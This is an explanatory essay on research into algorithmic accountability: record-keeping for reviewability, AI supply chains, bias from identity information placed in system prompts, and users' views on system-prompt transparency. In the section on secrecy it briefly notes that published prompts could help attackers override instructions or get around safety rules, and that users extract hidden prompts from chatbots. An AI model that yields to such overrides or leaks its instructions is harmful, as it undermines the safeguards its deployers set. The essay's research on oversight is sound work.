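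Singh and his co-authors proposed that organisations keep records that are relevant to whoever will judge the process, accurate, no more detailed than necessary, and understandable to that audience. They didn't want organisations to record everything, because huge logs are expensive, put people's privacy at risk and can make the important facts hard to find. Records should also cover what staff and software actually did, since this often differs from what the manual says.

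### Who can use the records?

Good records might not have helped the Australian applicant, who was refused information that the supplier presumably had. Cobbe and colleagues partly address this by saying that buyers should be able to audit suppliers or compel them to provide information, citing the Australian case. But a contract with those terms would give the agency access. The applicant would still need a legal right to the records, or a court or regulator willing to demand them.

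Singh and his co-authors acknowledge that transparency "will only go so far without substantive accountability and control mechanisms". The lack of such mechanisms is less of a problem in the public sector, where a court can already review a decision and order a remedy. A private lender's customers may have no equivalent. Reviewability would set out what the lender should record, but other laws would have to determine who can read those records and what happens next.

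Staff may also keep bad records. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which Singh co-wrote, surveyed 100 people who managed, built or used algorithmic systems to find out whether keeping records for accountability changes how people work. The title adapts a term from Philip Agre, who used "capture" for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it.

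Of the 100 participants, 58 said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those thought the changes were positive. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described people changing data in bulk to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit. An auditor would catch this with a log of every edit only if they checked the edits.

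The survey also suggests that organisations keep most records for themselves. 87% of participants said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, but only 11% said that outsiders had queried or challenged the records. That fits the objection that records achieve little without someone to act on them, though it doesn't show whether outsiders had asked for access and not received it. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies, and participants could describe only what they knew of their own workplaces. The results therefore show that evasion happens, but not how common it is across organisations.

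### Algorithmic supply chains

Reviewability is easiest to apply when one organisation can document the whole process. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argued that this is often impossible. An algorithmic supply chain is the set of organisations whose data, models and services together produce one automated result. For example, universities have bought exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's face recognition. If Amazon's service recognised some students less reliably than others, the monitoring software would have the same fault, and the university might find out only when students complained.

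The "problem of many hands", already known to philosophers and lawyers, is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for something many people helped to produce. Cobbe and colleagues thought that renting software over the internet had made this problem worse. A company that once installed a component on its own machines may now send data to a service that its supplier still controls. The supplier can update the service, change its terms or withdraw it.

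The chain can also vary from one use to the next. A program that detects a face in a video might send the image to one company to identify the person, and then to another to raise an alert. If no face appears, neither company takes part, so an investigator may be unable to list everyone involved until after the event.

Singh and his co-authors did not hold everyone in a chain equally responsible, because some companies supply only storage or other support that has no real effect on the result, while others determine most of what the system can do. They wanted the law to take account of who does what for whom, with a particular focus on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, on which many other companies depend.

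They thought existing law often got this wrong. Under data protection law, the customer of an AI service is usually the "controller", with most of the legal duties, and the provider may be a "processor" that follows the customer's instructions. In practice, a small business has little power to give Amazon instructions, because it accepts a standard contract and has little idea how the service works.

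The EU's draft AI Act had a similar weakness. A customer who used a general-purpose service for something its maker hadn't intended could become responsible for how the maker had trained and tested it. The customer couldn't comply, and the maker, who could, wouldn't have to. The EU added duties for makers of general-purpose models before it adopted the Act in 2024.

### The accountability horizon

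Cobbe and colleagues used the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company can't see along its supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but often nothing further. Even within that range, it may know who the other companies are without knowing what they do.

This undermines risk assessment, which many AI laws and policies rely on. In the exam example, Amazon knows how it built its face recognition but may not know that a university uses the results to accuse students of cheating. The university knows about the accusations but can't inspect the training data. A proper assessment would need both kinds of knowledge, but it's possible that nobody has both.

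Singh and his co-authors said they were not offering concrete technical or organisational proposals, but they suggested some ways to see further along the chain of companies behind an AI system. Companies could track data as it moves between them, as in the group's earlier work on decision provenance. Laws could require companies to disclose their arrangements. AI providers could also check who their customers are and what they want the service for, as banks do, though this would reveal only the next step or two in the chain.

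A simpler solution might be strict liability, which would make one organisation liable whatever its part in the failure. A reviewer noted in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work, that the problem of many hands had already led to such proposals. A student wrongly accused of cheating could then sue the university without tracing the chain. But the university can't repair Amazon's model, and may be too small a customer to make Amazon repair it or share the cost. Strict liability would help the student get compensation, but it might do little to prevent the next mistake unless it also applied to the company that could fix the fault.

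*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the organisation that uses the AI would remain responsible, but regulators would also consider what others in the chain contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. It adds that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. Disclosure alone can't solve that problem, because there may be no company that knows about the risk before the system is in use.

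### A map of the supply chain

Cobbe, Veale and Singh relied on a few examples and simplified diagrams in their paper. In 2026, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, with data on how thousands of organisations are connected. They started with 36 major developers of AI models and searched the web month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs. They then used a language model to identify the relationships each document described, such as one company supplying computing power to another or investing in it.

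The result covers more than 13,000 documents, dated from November 2022 to October 2026, and about 9,700 organisations. Anyone can search it and trace a relationship back to the original document. A regulator could use it to find companies that many others depend on, or see links that a single customer would miss.

But Cen and colleagues could include only relationships that someone had made public, and their coverage is best around the large developers where they began. The map is also more useful to people studying the industry than to people disputing a particular decision, because it shows connections between organisations. A student challenging an exam result needs to know which services handled her video that day, and for that she would still need records from the companies involved.

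### Do system prompts make models biased?

Singh's recent work at RC-Trust is on system prompts, which are one part of these supply chains. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions to a chatbot that takes precedence over what users type. It is usually written by the chatbot's developer or deployer and hidden from users. The company that develops a model might instruct it to be helpful, and the makers of a recipe app built on the model might add an instruction to suggest healthy food. A user who asks what to cook sees neither instruction, and the app's makers may not see the developer's.

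Anna Neumann, a researcher at RC-Trust and the University of Duisburg-Essen, led a study of these prompts with Elisabeth Kirsten, Muhammad Bilal Zafar and Singh. *Position is Power* (2025) tested whether a model behaves differently when information about the user is in the system prompt instead of the user's message. The researchers used six models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of three companies. They also used 50 descriptions of people, based mainly on categories that EU data protection law specially protects, including religion, political views, disability and sexual orientation.

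In the first experiment, they told a model that it was talking to, say, a Christian, and asked it to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups. They repeated this for every kind of user. Another program then scored how negative each description was. Their calculation had three steps:

1. For each group described, they subtracted the lowest negativity score from the highest across all the kinds of user. A large result meant that the description depended heavily on who was asking.
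2. They averaged these ranges over all the groups.
3. They did this separately for the two positions, then subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average.

A positive number therefore means descriptions varied more when the user's identity was in the system prompt. Negativity scores like these normally run from 0 to 1.

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o-mini: −0.003 | GPT-4o: 0.127 |
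| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku: 0.227 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.335 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B: 0.062 | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 0.197 |

The gap in bias between system prompts and user messages was larger in each company's bigger model. Neumann and colleagues wrote that system prompts produced more bias in all the models, but GPT-4o-mini showed practically no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest gap. It described centrists critically, as maintaining economic inequality, when its system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user gave the same identity in a message.

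However, the researchers changed the wording as well as the position. Their system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message said only "I am" followed by the identity. Some of the difference may come from that extra instruction. To separate the two effects, they would have needed identical wording in both places.

In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as choosing who should receive an organ transplant. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt said the user was Black, and A, B, C, D when the user said so. The two rankings put five of the six possible pairs of cases in the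 same order and one pair in the opposite order, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

When the prompts stated the user's identity outright, putting it in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those given with no identity in all of the six models except Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper describes the shifts from the two positions as similar in size. The identity belonged to the person asking, not to the patients, so the changes show that irrelevant information affected the rankings, but not that the models gave any group fewer resources.

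Newer models have replaced all six, so the figures don't measure how biased today's chatbots are. Whatever the exact figures, an auditor who tests a model without its deployer's system prompt is testing something different from what the public uses, so Neumann and colleagues recommended including these prompts in audits.

### What do users want to see and control?

Neumann then worked with Singh and Yulu Pi, a researcher at Duisburg-Essen and the University of Warwick, to find out what real system prompts contain and what users think of them. Their paper won a best paper award at CHI 2026, a leading conference on how people use computers. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 prompts and sorted their contents into seven topics:

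- the AI's role and identity
- its abilities and areas of knowledge
- its style of communication
- safety, security and compliance with the law
- its tools and technical operation
- its values
- the quality of its answers

Only 32 of the prompts came from official sources. Another 1,107 came from a single online collection of prompts for specialised chatbots, such as one that teaches German to beginners. The seven topics may well apply widely, but the collection can't show how often each appears in the chatbots most people use.

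The researchers then showed examples to 109 people and asked for their views. About 89% wanted to see some form of the system prompt, including 21% who said it depended on the situation. The most popular forms were the complete prompt, at 27%, and a summary, at 23%. Many wanted this information when they first used a system, after updates and whenever they looked in the settings.

About 79% of participants wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it without restrictions. More preferred to set preferences, choose from ready-made options or let the system adapt automatically. One participant worried about damaging the quality of the answers. Participants were most comfortable with instructions about safety and least comfortable with those that gave the AI a role or identity.

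These percentages don't represent the public. The participants were English speakers on Prolific who had already used conversational AI, and more than half lived in the UK or the US. Two-thirds had a university degree, and only 12% had been completely unaware that system prompts existed. Even a random sample of this size would give the 89% figure a margin of error of about six percentage points.

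The survey also recorded only what people said they wanted, which may differ from what they would do. Someone may tick a box asking for the full prompt and never read it, particularly if it runs to hundreds of lines. The preference for some openness was strong enough that it probably extends beyond these 109 people, but it is much less certain that their choices between formats do.

### The case for secrecy

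Neumann, Pi and Singh summarise several possible reasons developers have for hiding system prompts. Publishing the text could help attackers write messages that override the instructions or get around safety rules, and it could reveal methods to competitors. Among participants, 73% accepted security risks as a valid argument against publication, and 57% accepted the risk of misuse.

Singh and his co-authors suggest that developers could disclose different amounts of detail about a system prompt to different people. A user might see a short guide to the prompt's main priorities and find the full technical details in the settings. To make system prompts reviewable, developers could also record each change, with the reason and the person responsible, and let independent auditors examine the record.

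The proposal doesn't fully answer the security objection, because an attacker can open the settings too. It would be safer to show the text of sensitive instructions only to auditors and give the public a summary. But secrecy already offers limited protection. Anthropic and xAI publish some of their prompts, and online communities share many others that users have extracted from chatbots.

xAI's published prompts for its chatbot Grok show why a history of changes is useful. On 9 July 2025, the company removed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. It added a similar one three days later. On 15 July it told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. Outsiders could follow these changes because xAI had made the files public, but the wording alone didn't tell them who had decided on each change or why.

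The wording of a system prompt also does not establish how a chatbot will behave. Neumann, Pi and Singh point out that models sometimes fail to follow their system prompts, especially in long conversations, and that people disagree about what instructions such as "be fair" mean. They therefore want developers to test what a prompt does before and after release, and share the results with auditors.
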